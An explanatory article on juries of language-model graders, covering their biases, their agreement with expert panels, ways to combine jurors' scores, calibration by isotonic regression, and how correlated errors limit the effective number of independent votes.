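# Juries of language models as graders, and their calibration to expert panels with isotonic regression

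## Grading by language model and the need for a human standard

An *LLM judge* is a large language model (LLM) that a researcher prompts to score or compare the outputs of other models. An *LLM jury* is a group of such judges, called jurors, that grade the same output, plus a rule for combining their scores. Juries often rank outputs much as human experts do but score them higher or lower overall. Some researchers therefore ask a panel of experts to score a sample of the outputs, then use the panel's scores to convert the jury's scores to the panel's scale, which they call calibration.

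Open-ended output needs a grader. A computer can mark a multiple-choice exam against a key, but a diagnosis with its reasoning has many acceptable wordings, and a fluent one may still be wrong. Older automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words an output shares with a reference text, which is a poor way to tell whether two differently worded diagnoses name the same disease. Physicians can tell, but their time is scarce. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues, 2026) describes VALID, a study of AI diagnosis at a public hospital in Johannesburg, in which panels of two specialists scored 330 diagnoses and a jury of three models scored about ten times as many.

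Grading by language model is a recent practice, which *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) traces to work by Zheng and colleagues in 2023. That work showed that capable models can evaluate at scale, but with systematic biases. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) tracked the practice across 3,334 papers on text generation from four conference series. Before 2023, fewer than 1% of the papers used an LLM judge. In 2025, 46% used one, while 43% used human evaluation. Only 16% of that year's papers checked the judge against human judgments.

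### What a judge receives and returns

A judge's prompt usually contains a role, instructions, the criteria and their definitions, any reference answers, the input and the required output (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, *LLJ Cards*, 2026). The written criteria form the rubric. Prompts in medicine often add a few worked examples and a fixed response format, according to the review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026).

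A reference answer makes grading a diagnosis easier, because the grader has to compare two diagnoses rather than make one. *Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?* (Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues, 2026) examines the VALID jury, in which each juror received the expert panel's diagnoses and reasoning as the correct answer but did not receive the patient's file. The benefit of a reference varies and can be small. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with physician-labelled criteria, adding a physician's ideal answer to one grader's material raised its accuracy from 77.3% to 79.1%.

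What comes back takes one of three forms:

- **A graded score.** The VALID jurors gave each diagnosis 1 to 5 on four dimensions: the diagnosis itself, the differential diagnosis (the alternatives considered at admission), the clinical reasoning, and the risk of treating the patient accordingly.
- **A yes or no.** Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations...*, put seven such questions to their judges about chatbot replies to users with symptoms of psychosis. One asked whether the reply validated the user's delusion.
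- **A preference.** The judge reads two outputs and picks the better one.

The choice among preferences, scores and yes-or-no verdicts matters because a jury can be too strict or too lenient only if its grades have an absolute level. Scores have one, and so does the share of yeses among yes-or-no verdicts, but a preference only ranks one output above another and doesn't show whether both are excellent or both dangerous.

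Judges' scores also depend on features that have little to do with quality. The best-known biases favour longer answers, answers in a particular position (first or second of a pair), and answers from the judge's own model family. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found position, length and own-output biases in judges that read images as well as text.

Position and length bias have changed a good deal in text-only judges. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, swapped the order of answer pairs and measured how many more verdicts changed than when the same prompt was sent again. The excess was at most 6 in 100 for five models of 2026, against 37 and 21 for two judges of 2024. All five newer models marked good answers down for padding, the reverse of the old length bias. Position bias still varies widely between models, though. Norman, Rivera and Hughes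 (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges and found almost no relation between length and verdict in any of them, but the most position-biased, the small model Qwen 3 8B, favoured one position about 69% of the time. A jury that scores outputs one at a time avoids position bias because it doesn't compare answers in pairs.

Judges' bias toward their own model family is harder to rule out. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) compared how different judges treated the same family's answers, and found that judges from that family supported them 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more. The four families they tested were older open-weight models. *Play Favorites* (2025) reports a similar tendency in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In VALID, however, Rouillard and colleagues found a difference of at most 0.041 points on the five-point scale when the juror and the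 diagnosing model came from the same vendor, which is statistically compatible with no difference. The reference answer may partly explain this, because it leaves less room for a juror's own preferences.

### From one judge to several

Even without favouritism, different models can give the same answers very different scores. *MAM-AI* (2026), on a medical question-answering system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, compares five candidate judges on the same 6,853 items. Each item paired an answer with a criterion that physicians had marked as met or not met. The physicians marked 77% as met. GPT-5 marked nearly 19 percentage points fewer, and the largest open models marked more than the physicians had.

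Using several judges reduces dependence on any one. If the judges make different errors, an average or a majority vote cancels some of those errors. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025), ten models checked whether clinical summaries contained certain facts, and their combined verdict agreed with the majority of seven physicians better than any single model's did. On a chance-corrected scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the jury scored 0.81 and a single physician scored 0.67.

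The gain is not guaranteed. Reese and colleagues' three-model jury scored 0.74 on the same kind of scale, while its members scored 0.75, 0.68 and 0.56 on their own. Voting did slightly worse than the best judge but much better than the worst, which is useful when nobody knows in advance which judge is best. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) summarises similar advice from Google, which recommends running at least two different models on the same output and checking the verdicts against human experts.

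The second half of that advice is needed because a vote or an average cannot remove an error that all the jurors share. All three VALID jurors scored below the expert panels on every dimension, so their mean was also lower, by about one point out of five. *PatientAgentBench* (2026) reports the same pattern for AI agents that talk to patients. Its jury scored 0.95 points below licensed clinicians on clinical safety, 0.67 below on workflow accuracy and 0.52 below on triage quality. Someone who saw only the jury's scores would conclude that the agents were less safe than clinicians thought. Adding more outputs or rerunning the jury would not reveal this gap, which shows up only when experts score the same outputs.

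Agreement with human experts also needs to be checked separately for each criterion. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) cites a study of empathic communication in which agreement between experts and LLMs ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 dimensions. An average would have hidden the dimensions with the lowest agreement. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose a test of whether a model can replace human annotators that needs only 50 to 100 examples and at least three people. Fitting a calibration curve is a different and more demanding use of human scores.

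### Four measures of agreement

Rouillard and colleagues compare their jury with the expert panels using four measures, each of which captures something different. In an invented example that illustrates them, a panel and a jury of two models score five outputs from 1 to 5, and the jury's score is the mean of its two models' scores.

| Output | Panel | Jury | Panel minus jury | Squared | Panel rank | Jury rank |
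|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 4 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 4 | 4 |
| E | 1 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 | 5 | 5 |

The **offset** is the panel's mean score minus the jury's mean score on the same outputs, which here is 3.0 − 2.4 = 0.6. A positive offset means the jury is stricter. Some papers, such as *PatientAgentBench*, subtract the other way round, so readers need to check the sign before comparing studies. An offset of zero can hide large errors if the jury is too strict on some outputs and too lenient on others.

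The **root mean squared error** (RMSE) is the square root of the mean squared difference, so positive and negative errors do not cancel. Here the squared differences sum to 3.5 and their mean is 0.70, which gives an RMSE of about 0.84 points. Squaring gives large misses more weight, and output A alone contributes almost two thirds of the sum. The mean squared error is the squared offset (0.36) plus the variance of the differences (0.34). Adding 0.6 to every jury score, the best uniform shift, would remove the first part and reduce the RMSE to about 0.58.

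**Spearman's rank correlation** (ρ) ignores the scores themselves and compares the two rankings. It runs from −1, for exactly reversed orders, to 1, for identical ones. When there are no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between an output's two ranks and n is the number of outputs. Only A and B have changed places, so Σd² = 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Adding 0.6 to every jury score, or halving them all, would leave ρ at 0.9. A jury can therefore rank outputs almost as the panel does and still be far from the panel's scores.

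**Cohen's kappa** (κ) asks how far two graders agree beyond what chance would produce. For yes-or-no verdicts and other categories,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed share of agreement and pₑ is the share to expect if each grader kept the same overall mix of verdicts but handed them out at random. The *MAM-AI* data show why the correction is needed. A program that answers "met" every time agrees with the physicians on 77% of the items. Chance agreement is also 77%, so its kappa is zero. Norman and colleagues found that judges with about 85% raw agreement on MT-Bench, a widely used set of human preferences between chatbot answers, had a kappa of only about 0.48. Their raw figure leaves out the pairs that people called a tie, so chance may not account for the whole gap.

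Plain kappa treats a 4 against a 5 as just as wrong as a 1 against a 5, which makes little sense on a graded scale. The **quadratic weighted** version weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so that a miss of two points costs four times as much as a miss of one. It equals

κ = 1 − (mean squared difference observed) / (mean squared difference expected by chance),

and the chance figure comes from pairing every panel score with every jury score. In the example the observed figure is 0.70, the mean over all 25 pairings is 3.70, and weighted kappa is about 0.81. Unlike ρ, it suffers when the jury's level is off: with the 0.6 added back, it would rise to about 0.90. *MedConsultBench* (2026), a benchmark for medical consultation agents, follows the usual division of labour, with plain kappa for yes-or-no judgments and the quadratic version for graded ones.

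### Two meanings of calibration

Papers on LLM judges use the word "calibration" for two different things, sometimes without saying which.

In machine learning, calibration usually concerns a model's stated confidence. When a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% probability are right. Testing this requires a probability for each verdict. Lukassen and colleagues tested it on typed decision models, which return a probability for every allowed answer and generate no text. They sorted the verdicts into ten bins by confidence, took the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of correct verdicts, and averaged the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. The result is the *expected calibration error*. One model, Solar Decide, had an error of 0.25 on a set of everyday user questions. Its confidence averaged 90%, but only 67% of its verdicts were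 right.

The other meaning of calibration concerns the scale of the scores and does not involve probabilities. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) measures each judge's bias as the mean human score minus the judge's mean score, then adjusts the judge's scores with isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never decreases. A judge can report its confidence accurately when it picks the better of two answers and still score everything a point too low. Lukassen and colleagues compared calibration in the first sense with bias across their decision models and found that good calibration does not protect against bias. Calibrating a jury to an expert panel is calibration in the second sense. It changes what a score of 3 stands for and requires expert scores for some of the same outputs.

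## How a jury is assembled and its scores combined

### The panel of 2024

Much of the later work on LLM juries refers to *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the language-model developer Cohere. At the time, researchers who graded with a model usually chose one large model such as GPT-4. Verga and colleagues proposed a panel of three smaller models from different families, each grading independently: Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

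The panel was tested on six datasets in three settings. Two were question answering, one with questions that needed a single search and the other with questions that needed several. The jurors compared each answer with a reference and marked it correct or incorrect, and the majority vote set the grade. The third setting used 500 hard prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on pairs of chatbot answers. There the jurors gave scores from 1 to 5 and the panel took the mean, because three jurors often produced no clear majority.

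On the three datasets of single-search questions, the panel's kappa with human annotators was 0.76, 0.91 and 0.87, against 0.63, 0.84 and 0.83 for GPT-4. On the Chatbot Arena prompts, the panel's ranking of models correlated at 0.92 with the ranking from human votes, against 0.82 for GPT-4. Part of the gap came from GPT-4's weakness at this kind of question-answer matching. An instruction not to overthink raised its kappa on the first question dataset from 0.63 to 0.73. The panel was barely better than its best member, Haiku, which alone reached 0.75, 0.89 and 0.87 on the three question datasets.

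The panel also reduced judges' bias toward models from their own family. On one set of multi-search questions, the judges that were also being tested inflated their own accuracy more than any other judge did. On the Chatbot Arena prompts, GPT-4 ranked another version of GPT-4 second, while human voters ranked it fourth. Across the models tested, the differences between the panel's accuracy scores and the human ones had a standard deviation of 2.2 points, compared with 6.1 for GPT-3.5 as a single judge. The panel was also seven to eight times cheaper than GPT-4 Turbo. Its three models together cost $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens, compared with $10 and $30 for GPT-4 Turbo.

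### Choosing the jurors

Juries of three models from three vendors are still common, but many juries now use the vendors' large models. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), for example, takes a majority vote of GPT-5.4 Thinking, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Such a jury costs more than any one of its members, so the reasons to use it are accuracy and spreading the risk of bias across vendors.

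Some juries exclude a juror when its own vendor made the model under test. *DLawBench* (2026), a benchmark of legal consultations, does this and averages the two remaining scores. Exclusion removes favouritism but can be unfair in another way. If the strictest juror is excluded whenever its vendor's models are graded, those models face a more lenient jury than their competitors do.

Adding jurors stops helping after the first few. Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026), in *RoPoLL*, found that error fell sharply from one juror to three, but a fourth made no clear difference. Adding weak jurors can make the scores worse. *Who Judges the Judge?* ranked ten models by how well they graded the completeness of summaries, then averaged the scores of the best two, the best three and so on. The rank correlation with human scores rose from 0.46 with two jurors to 0.48 with four or five, then fell to 0.43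 with all ten.

Equally strong jurors may add little accuracy if they make the same mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026) formed all ten possible three-model juries from its five best small judges. The best jury was right on 89.61% of items, and the best single judge on 89.55%.

### One set of scores, several verdicts

In this invented example, five jurors score four outputs from 1 to 5. A score of 4 or 5 counts as a vote to accept the output, and a lower score counts as a vote to reject it.

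| Output | Scores of jurors 1–5 | Mean | Median | Weighted mean | Majority | Two-vote veto | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5, 5, 4, 4, 1 | 3.8 | 4 | 3.0 | accept | accept | reject |
| Q | 4, 4, 4, 2, 1 | 3.0 | 4 | 2.4 | accept | reject | reject |
| R | 5, 5, 3, 3, 3 | 3.8 | 3 | 3.4 | reject | reject | reject |
| S | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4.0 | 4 | 4.0 | accept | accept | accept |

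The mean is the sum of the scores divided by the number of jurors, and the median is the middle score in ranked order. The weighted mean gives some jurors more influence than others, here with weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4, as if earlier evidence had shown juror 5 to be the most reliable. A majority rule accepts an output when more than half the jurors accept it, and a unanimity rule accepts it only when all of them do. A *minority veto* rejects an output if a set number of jurors, fewer than a majority, vote against it.

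The rules rank outputs differently and accept different ones. The mean ranks R above Q, while the median ranks Q above R. Majority, veto and unanimity differ only in how many votes are needed to reject an output. In a jury of five, majority needs three, veto two and unanimity one. Lowering that number rejects more bad outputs, but also more good ones.

Output P shows why no rule is best in every case. Four jurors accept it and juror 5 gives it the lowest score. If juror 5's reply was garbled and the software recorded a 1, taking the median correctly ignores that score. If juror 5 alone noticed a dangerous mistake, requiring unanimity correctly rejects the output. The five scores are the same in both cases, so choosing a rule takes some outside knowledge of how jurors fail.

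| Rule | Human labels needed? | Error it reduces | Error it adds or leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | No | Random error in single jurors | One failed juror shifts the score |
| Median | No | The pull of one extreme score | Ignores a lone juror who is right |
| Majority | No | Isolated wrong votes | Keeps errors that most jurors make |
| Unanimity | No | Bad outputs accepted | More good outputs rejected |
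| Minority veto | Yes, to choose the number of votes | Bad outputs accepted | Some more good outputs rejected |
| Weights fitted to labels | Yes | Influence of unreliable jurors | May not suit new kinds of output |
| Weights without labels | No | Influence of erratic jurors | Keeps errors that most jurors make |

### Mean or median

The mean works best when jurors' errors are random, centred on zero and rarely large. If the errors are also independent, averaging the scores of n jurors divides the variance of the error by n. But jurors sometimes refuse to grade, give almost everything top marks, or return a reply that the software cannot read and records as zero. Among the 13 judges that Acharya and colleagues tested, unreadable replies averaged 0.6% on one dataset and 3.4% on another, where the smallest judge's rate reached 33%.

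A failed juror moves the mean by its error divided by the number of jurors. In a jury of three, a false 1 in place of a 4 lowers the mean by a full point, whereas the median stays between the other two scores. For jurors that score several qualities at once, Acharya and colleagues recommend the *geometric median*, which is the set of scores with the smallest total distance to the jurors' sets of scores. With only one quality, it is the ordinary median.

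One paper compared the geometric median with the mean as ways to combine jurors' scores. When 30% of the scores were replaced with random extremes on a scale from 0 to 4, a three-model jury had an RMSE of 1.18 with the geometric median and about 1.45 with the mean. With no scores replaced, the geometric median's error was at most 6.4% higher than the mean's, and usually less than 1% higher. The paper also reports gaps of several hundredfold between the two methods, but those come from planted scores far outside the scale, which a range check would catch.

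Without planted failures, neither the median nor the mean is consistently better. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, drew 100 random five-model juries from a pool of ten models and compared their combined scores with human ratings. The median had a slightly higher rank correlation than the mean on news summaries (0.548 against 0.543), but a lower one on dialogue (0.669 against 0.703). One likely reason for the lower correlation is that the median of five whole-number scores is also a whole number, which creates more ties.

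The choice between the median and the mean matters most when jurors disagree. If two jurors give 1 and the third gives 0, for example, the median is 1 and the mean is 0.67. *DLawBench* uses the median for its three-juror scores. On the two criteria that required the most case-specific legal judgment, using the mean would have changed more than half the scores by over 0.05. In VALID, the jurors agreed so closely that Bassett and colleagues saw no clear advantage in the median and used the mean.

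A median also needs an odd number of jurors or a rule for ties. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, a jury of four split evenly on 7% to 23% of items, depending on the dataset, which left those items with no single median.

Taking the most common score, which is majority voting applied to a graded scale, does worse than either. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) combined scores from reworded versions of the same prompt. On three datasets, the most common score had a correlation of 0.44 to 0.47 with human scores, and the mean had 0.54 or 0.55. Keeping only the items on which more than half the versions agreed raised the correlation to between 0.55 and 0.63, but left the other items without a score. Using the mean for those items gave a lower correlation than using the mean for every item on two of the three datasets.

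### Unanimity and the minority veto

Unanimity suits tasks in which accepting a bad output does much more harm than rejecting a good one. Ullah and Serwadda (2026), in *Vibe Coding on Trial*, tested it on SQL database queries. Six open-weight models each wrote one query for each of 82 requests, 492 in all. The researchers ran every query on ten databases and counted it as correct only if its results always matched those of a human-written query. They then had all 63 possible juries of one to six of the same models judge the queries.

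Single judges varied widely. Some accepted nearly all the correct queries but also more than 60% of the wrong ones. When a jury accepts a query only if every juror does, adding a juror can only turn acceptances into rejections, so neither acceptance rate can rise. The best juries of two or three still accepted almost every correct query and somewhat fewer than 60% of the wrong ones. Juries of four or five accepted few wrong queries but rejected more correct ones.

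Ullah and Serwadda scored each jury by the share of correct queries it accepted minus the share of wrong queries it accepted. The best single judge scored just under 0.4, and the best pairs and trios scored only slightly higher. Requiring unanimity therefore made the juries stricter but not much better at telling right from wrong. Membership mattered as well as size. Juries with the two strongest models often ranked near the top, and juries with weaker ones near the bottom. The study did not test majority voting or a minority veto, so it cannot show whether unanimity works better than either.

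*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), a study led from the National University of Singapore, tested a minority veto. Fourteen models wrote comments on 366 faulty programs by high-school students, then judged all the comments as valid or invalid. Human experts labelled the comments from six of the models. The judges typically recognised more than 96% of the valid comments but fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. Only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid, so this weakness did not show in overall accuracy.

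The aim was to estimate what share of each model's comments were valid. The maximum error is the largest gap, in percentage points, between the estimated and true shares.

| Method | Use of human labels | Maximum error |
|---|---|---|
| Worst single judge | None | 17.6 |
| Majority, with missing verdicts | None | 14.8 |
| Majority, after data repair | None | 4.8 |
| Veto by four judges, after data repair | To choose the number four | 2.8 |
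| Regression correction | Five models' comments | 1.2 |

The veto accounts for only part of the drop in error from 14.8 to 2.8. At first, 9.7% of the verdicts were missing or unreadable, and each one counted against the comment because a comment needed eight "valid" votes to pass. Software repairs cut the missing share to 3.5% and the majority's error to 4.8. On the same repaired data, the veto lowered the error by only another 2 points. Missing verdicts barely affect the veto, though, because it counts only votes to reject.

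The estimated share of valid comments can be nearly right even when many individual verdicts are wrong. The four-vote veto passed 95.5% of the valid comments and caught only 30.9% of the invalid ones. If 92.5% of comments are valid, it wrongly rejects about 4.2 in every 100 and wrongly accepts about 5.2, so the two errors nearly cancel. For a weaker model with only 80% valid comments, the same rates would give an estimate of about 90%. Even a one-vote veto would have missed more than a quarter of the invalid comments, because all 14 judges passed them.

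The regression correction works on the share directly. Let g be the true share of valid comments, t the share of valid comments that a judge recognises, and r the share of invalid ones it recognises. The share that the judge calls valid is then

p = g·t + (1 − g)(1 − r), so g = (p − 1 + r) / (t + r − 1).

Suppose a judge has t = 0.97 and r = 0.25 and approves 95% of a model's comments. The formula gives g = 0.20 / 0.22, or about 91%. Because the denominator is so small, an error of one point in p moves g by about 4.5 points. Jain and colleagues therefore fitted all 14 judges and all 14 models together and tied the fit to the human labels. Without any labels, the maximum error was 15.8 points. With one labelled model it was about the same as the best veto's, and with five it was 1.2 points.

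That last figure makes the method look somewhat better than it is. Fitting on five of the six labelled models leaves only one for testing, so the 1.2 is an average of errors on single models, while the veto's 2.8 is the largest error among all six. The method also assumes that t and r are the same for every model under test. It corrects only the overall share, so a teacher cannot use it to find out which comments are wrong.

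### Weights fitted to human labels

The simplest way to use labels is to give accurate jurors more weight, but this may change very little. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), accuracy-weighted voting beat a plain majority by 0.2 percentage points on one of four datasets and did no better on the others. Weighting by accuracy is the best rule only if jurors err independently once the true answer is fixed, as *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) explains, and models trained on similar text seldom err independently.

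Weights can also apply to a median. With the scores in order, the weighted median is the score at which the running total of the weights reaches half their sum. For output Q in the example, the weighted median is 2 and the plain median is 4. *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) uses a plain median by default but offers a weighted one, with weights based on jurors' past agreement with people.

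A juror may be good at some outputs and bad at others, which a fixed weight cannot reflect. Jury-on-Demand, the method that *Who Judges the Judge?* introduces, chooses jurors and weights separately for each output:

1. For each of ten candidate jurors, a classifier learns from human-scored examples to predict whether the juror's score will fall close to the human score. Its inputs are features of the text, such as length, readability, named entities and topic.
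2. For a new output, the system selects the jurors with the highest predicted reliability. The number of jurors is fixed in advance, at whatever worked best on a separate set of human-scored examples.
3. The final score is a weighted mean, in which each juror's weight is its predicted reliability divided by the total for the selected jurors.

If three selected jurors have predicted reliabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, their weights are 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25. Scores of 2, 4 and 4 then combine to 3.1, compared with a plain mean of 3.3.

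The benefit of Jury-on-Demand depends on the task. When jurors judged whether answers were faithful to retrieved documents, its rank correlation with human scores was 0.68, compared with 0.58 for the mean of all ten jurors, 0.63 for the best single juror and 0.65 for fixed weights from a linear regression. For the completeness of summaries, however, leaving out the weak jurors was enough, since the plain mean of the best four or five reached 0.48 and Jury-on-Demand peaked at 0.47 in the same comparison.

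The classifiers may also fail on unfamiliar material. Jury-on-Demand withheld one data source at a time from training, and its method still beat the plain mean on all three sources in one task. In another task, it beat the mean on three of four sources and scored 0.63 against the mean's 0.68 on the fourth.

### Weights without human labels

Some methods estimate jurors' reliability from the jurors' own verdicts. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, presented one for preferences at the machine-learning conference ICML. It extends the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each output a quality s and sets the probability that a judge prefers output i to output j at

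P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ)).

Qian and colleagues divide the quality difference sᵢ − sⱼ by σ, a number specific to each juror, and estimate all the qualities and σ values together. A juror with a smaller σ picks the better output more reliably. If two outputs differ in quality by 1, a juror with σ = 0.5 picks the better one with probability 0.88, and a juror with σ = 2 does so with probability 0.62. The second juror's preferences therefore have less effect on the final ranking.

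The method tends to assign a large σ to jurors that give inconsistent judgments, for instance by rating A above B, B above C and C above A. σ is a fair guide to a juror's quality. Across eight small open-weight models grading summaries, 1/σ had a correlation of 0.72 with how well each model's rankings matched human ones.

The combined ranking improved modestly. Averaging the jurors' preference probabilities gave a rank correlation of 0.452 with human scores, the ordinary Bradley–Terry model gave 0.494, and the version with juror weights gave 0.505. Most of the improvement came from fitting one consistent ranking, which does not require juror weights. The method needs the probabilities that a model assigns to its possible answers, which are unavailable for many commercial models. Because it works with preferences, it produces a ranking but no absolute scores.

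Ahn proposes a similar method for graded scores. It estimates how sharply each juror's scores respond to quality, and separately how strict the juror is at each step of the scale. An older method, Dawid–Skene, estimates how often each juror gives each score to outputs in each true category, which takes 20 numbers per juror on a five-point scale. Ahn's method takes five because it uses the order of the scores. Having fewer numbers to estimate helps when there are few outputs to learn from. With only 50 outputs, Dawid–Skene did worse than the plain mean on all three of Ahn's benchmarks.

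Ahn's method beat the mean on all three, with either 50 outputs or the full dataset, but only by 0.005 to 0.027 in rank correlation. It estimates an output's quality, then averages the scores the jurors would be expected to give an output of that quality. The combined score therefore stays at the jurors' own level, including any strictness they share.

Weights of this kind also cannot remove a shared bias. Qian and colleagues point out that, without human labels, a consistent but biased majority looks the same as a correct one.

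## How many independent opinions a jury holds

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The usual argument for adding jurors goes back to 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet published a theorem about majority votes. Suppose an odd number k of voters choose between two answers, and each picks the right one with the same probability p, which is above one half. If the voters err independently, the majority is right with probability

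P = Σ C(k, m) pᵐ (1 − p)ᵏ⁻ᵐ, summed over every m greater than k/2,

where C(k, m) is the number of ways to choose m voters from k. This probability approaches 1 as the number of voters grows. If each voter is right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of nine 90%.

Independence is a demanding assumption because it requires that neither the other voters nor any external factor influence a vote (*Bridging Dependence*, 2026). LLM jurors that grade separately do not influence one another, but they were trained on overlapping text and usually follow the same prompt, so one misleading output can lead several of them to grade it wrongly.

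Voting can still help when the votes are not independent. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) used a single model in three ways to classify speakers at city council meetings. The majority was right 87.7% of the time, more often than any of the three methods alone, because 24% to 30% of each method's errors were unique to that method. Without independence, though, adding votes is not guaranteed to bring the majority's accuracy close to 100%.

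### The effective number of votes

Researchers measure how far jurors depart from independence by recording a 1 for each output a juror gets wrong and a 0 for each it gets right, then correlating the jurors' records. If two jurors each err on 30% of outputs and their errors are independent, both will err on 9% of outputs. At a correlation of 0.39, both err on about 17%.

Let σ² be the variance of one juror's record and ρ the mean correlation between pairs of jurors. If all the jurors have the same variance, the average of k records has variance

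(1/k²) × [kσ² + k(k − 1)ρσ²] = (σ²/k) × [1 + (k − 1)ρ].

The first term in the brackets comes from the k jurors separately, and the second from the k(k − 1) ordered pairs. The average of n independent jurors has variance σ²/n. Setting the two variances equal and solving for n gives the **effective number of votes**:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

The formula comes from survey statistics, where it corrects for similar answers from people in the same cluster, such as a neighbourhood. At a correlation of 0.39, three jurors count as 3/1.78, or 1.7, independent votes, and nine count as 9/4.12, or 2.2. As the number of jurors, k, grows, the result approaches but never exceeds 1/ρ, which is about 2.6.

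Repeated votes from the same model add the least independent information. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 in juries of repeated votes from one Qwen3 model. At a correlation of 0.95, three votes are equivalent to 1.03 independent votes.

### Nine judges, about two votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, by Guneet Kohli of Apple, applied the formula to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main task was classification on three datasets. For MNLI and SNLI, the jurors decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. For AlphaNLI, they chose the better of two explanations for a pair of observations. Kohli used 1,000 items from each dataset, each labeled by 100 people, and counted the most common label as correct. A fourth test used RewardBench,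 which contains pairs of chatbot answers in which one is known to be better.

Kohli also estimated how accurate the jury would have been if its jurors' errors had been independent. For the sentence datasets, Kohli measured how often each juror confused one label with another, separately for items on which people disagreed little, somewhat or a lot, and then simulated jurors that had the same error rates but voted independently.

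| Dataset | Effective votes | Jury accuracy | Best single juror | Predicted accuracy if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On the three sentence datasets, the jury's accuracy was 8 to 22 percentage points below the accuracy predicted for independent jurors. The best single juror roughly matched the jury on MNLI and beat it on the other datasets.

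Even unanimous verdicts were wrong more often than they would have been if the jurors' errors were independent. On MNLI, all nine jurors were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51. Independent errors would have produced less than one item that all nine got wrong. On 29 of the 51, the jurors all chose the same wrong label, so 29 of the 319 unanimous verdicts were wrong, or 9.1%, compared with about 0.02% if errors had been independent.

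Changing the prompt did little to reduce the overlap. Rewording it or reversing the order of the labels left the effective number at about 2.2, and asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 1.94. Mixing vendors helped only slightly. The mean error correlation was about 0.44 within a model family and 0.39 between families. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60.

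Some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. A third of the items came from those on which people disagreed most, and on 22 of the 51 items that every juror got wrong, the "correct" label had less than half of the human votes. But ambiguity can't explain all the shared errors, because the nine jurors were still worth only 2.67 independent votes on MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed. People's errors overlap too, but less. Kohli estimated that ten human labels were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes.

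### Why a jury can still beat a single judge

These results are compatible with those of Verga and colleagues, whose jury of three small models beat GPT-4 in 2024, because the two studies made different comparisons. Verga and colleagues compared their jury with the judge that most researchers would have picked in advance, while Kohli used the juror that proved best once the human labels were known. The 2024 jury also had almost no advantage over its own best member.

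On MNLI, the majority vote of Kohli's nine jurors was also more accurate (72.0%) than the jurors were on average (67.5%). A majority can do worse than the best juror when several weaker jurors outvote it, but identifying the best juror requires human labels.

A jury can outperform each of its members even when their votes are highly correlated. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labels for online shopping, 21 judge configurations were worth about 2.6 independent votes, yet together they outperformed each configuration alone.

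### Newer models and larger juries

The nine models in Kohli's study are no longer the strongest available. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested newer ones on 400 RewardBench pairs. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three companies, but their errors had a mean correlation of 0.56, so together they were worth 1.4 independent votes. Ten judges, made by running each of five small open-weight models with two prompts, were worth 3.75.

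The majority vote of the three large models was nevertheless right on 93% of the pairs, compared with 60% for the ten small judges when ties counted as wrong. The effective number of votes measures how much the jurors' errors overlap, so a jury can have a low number and still be accurate.

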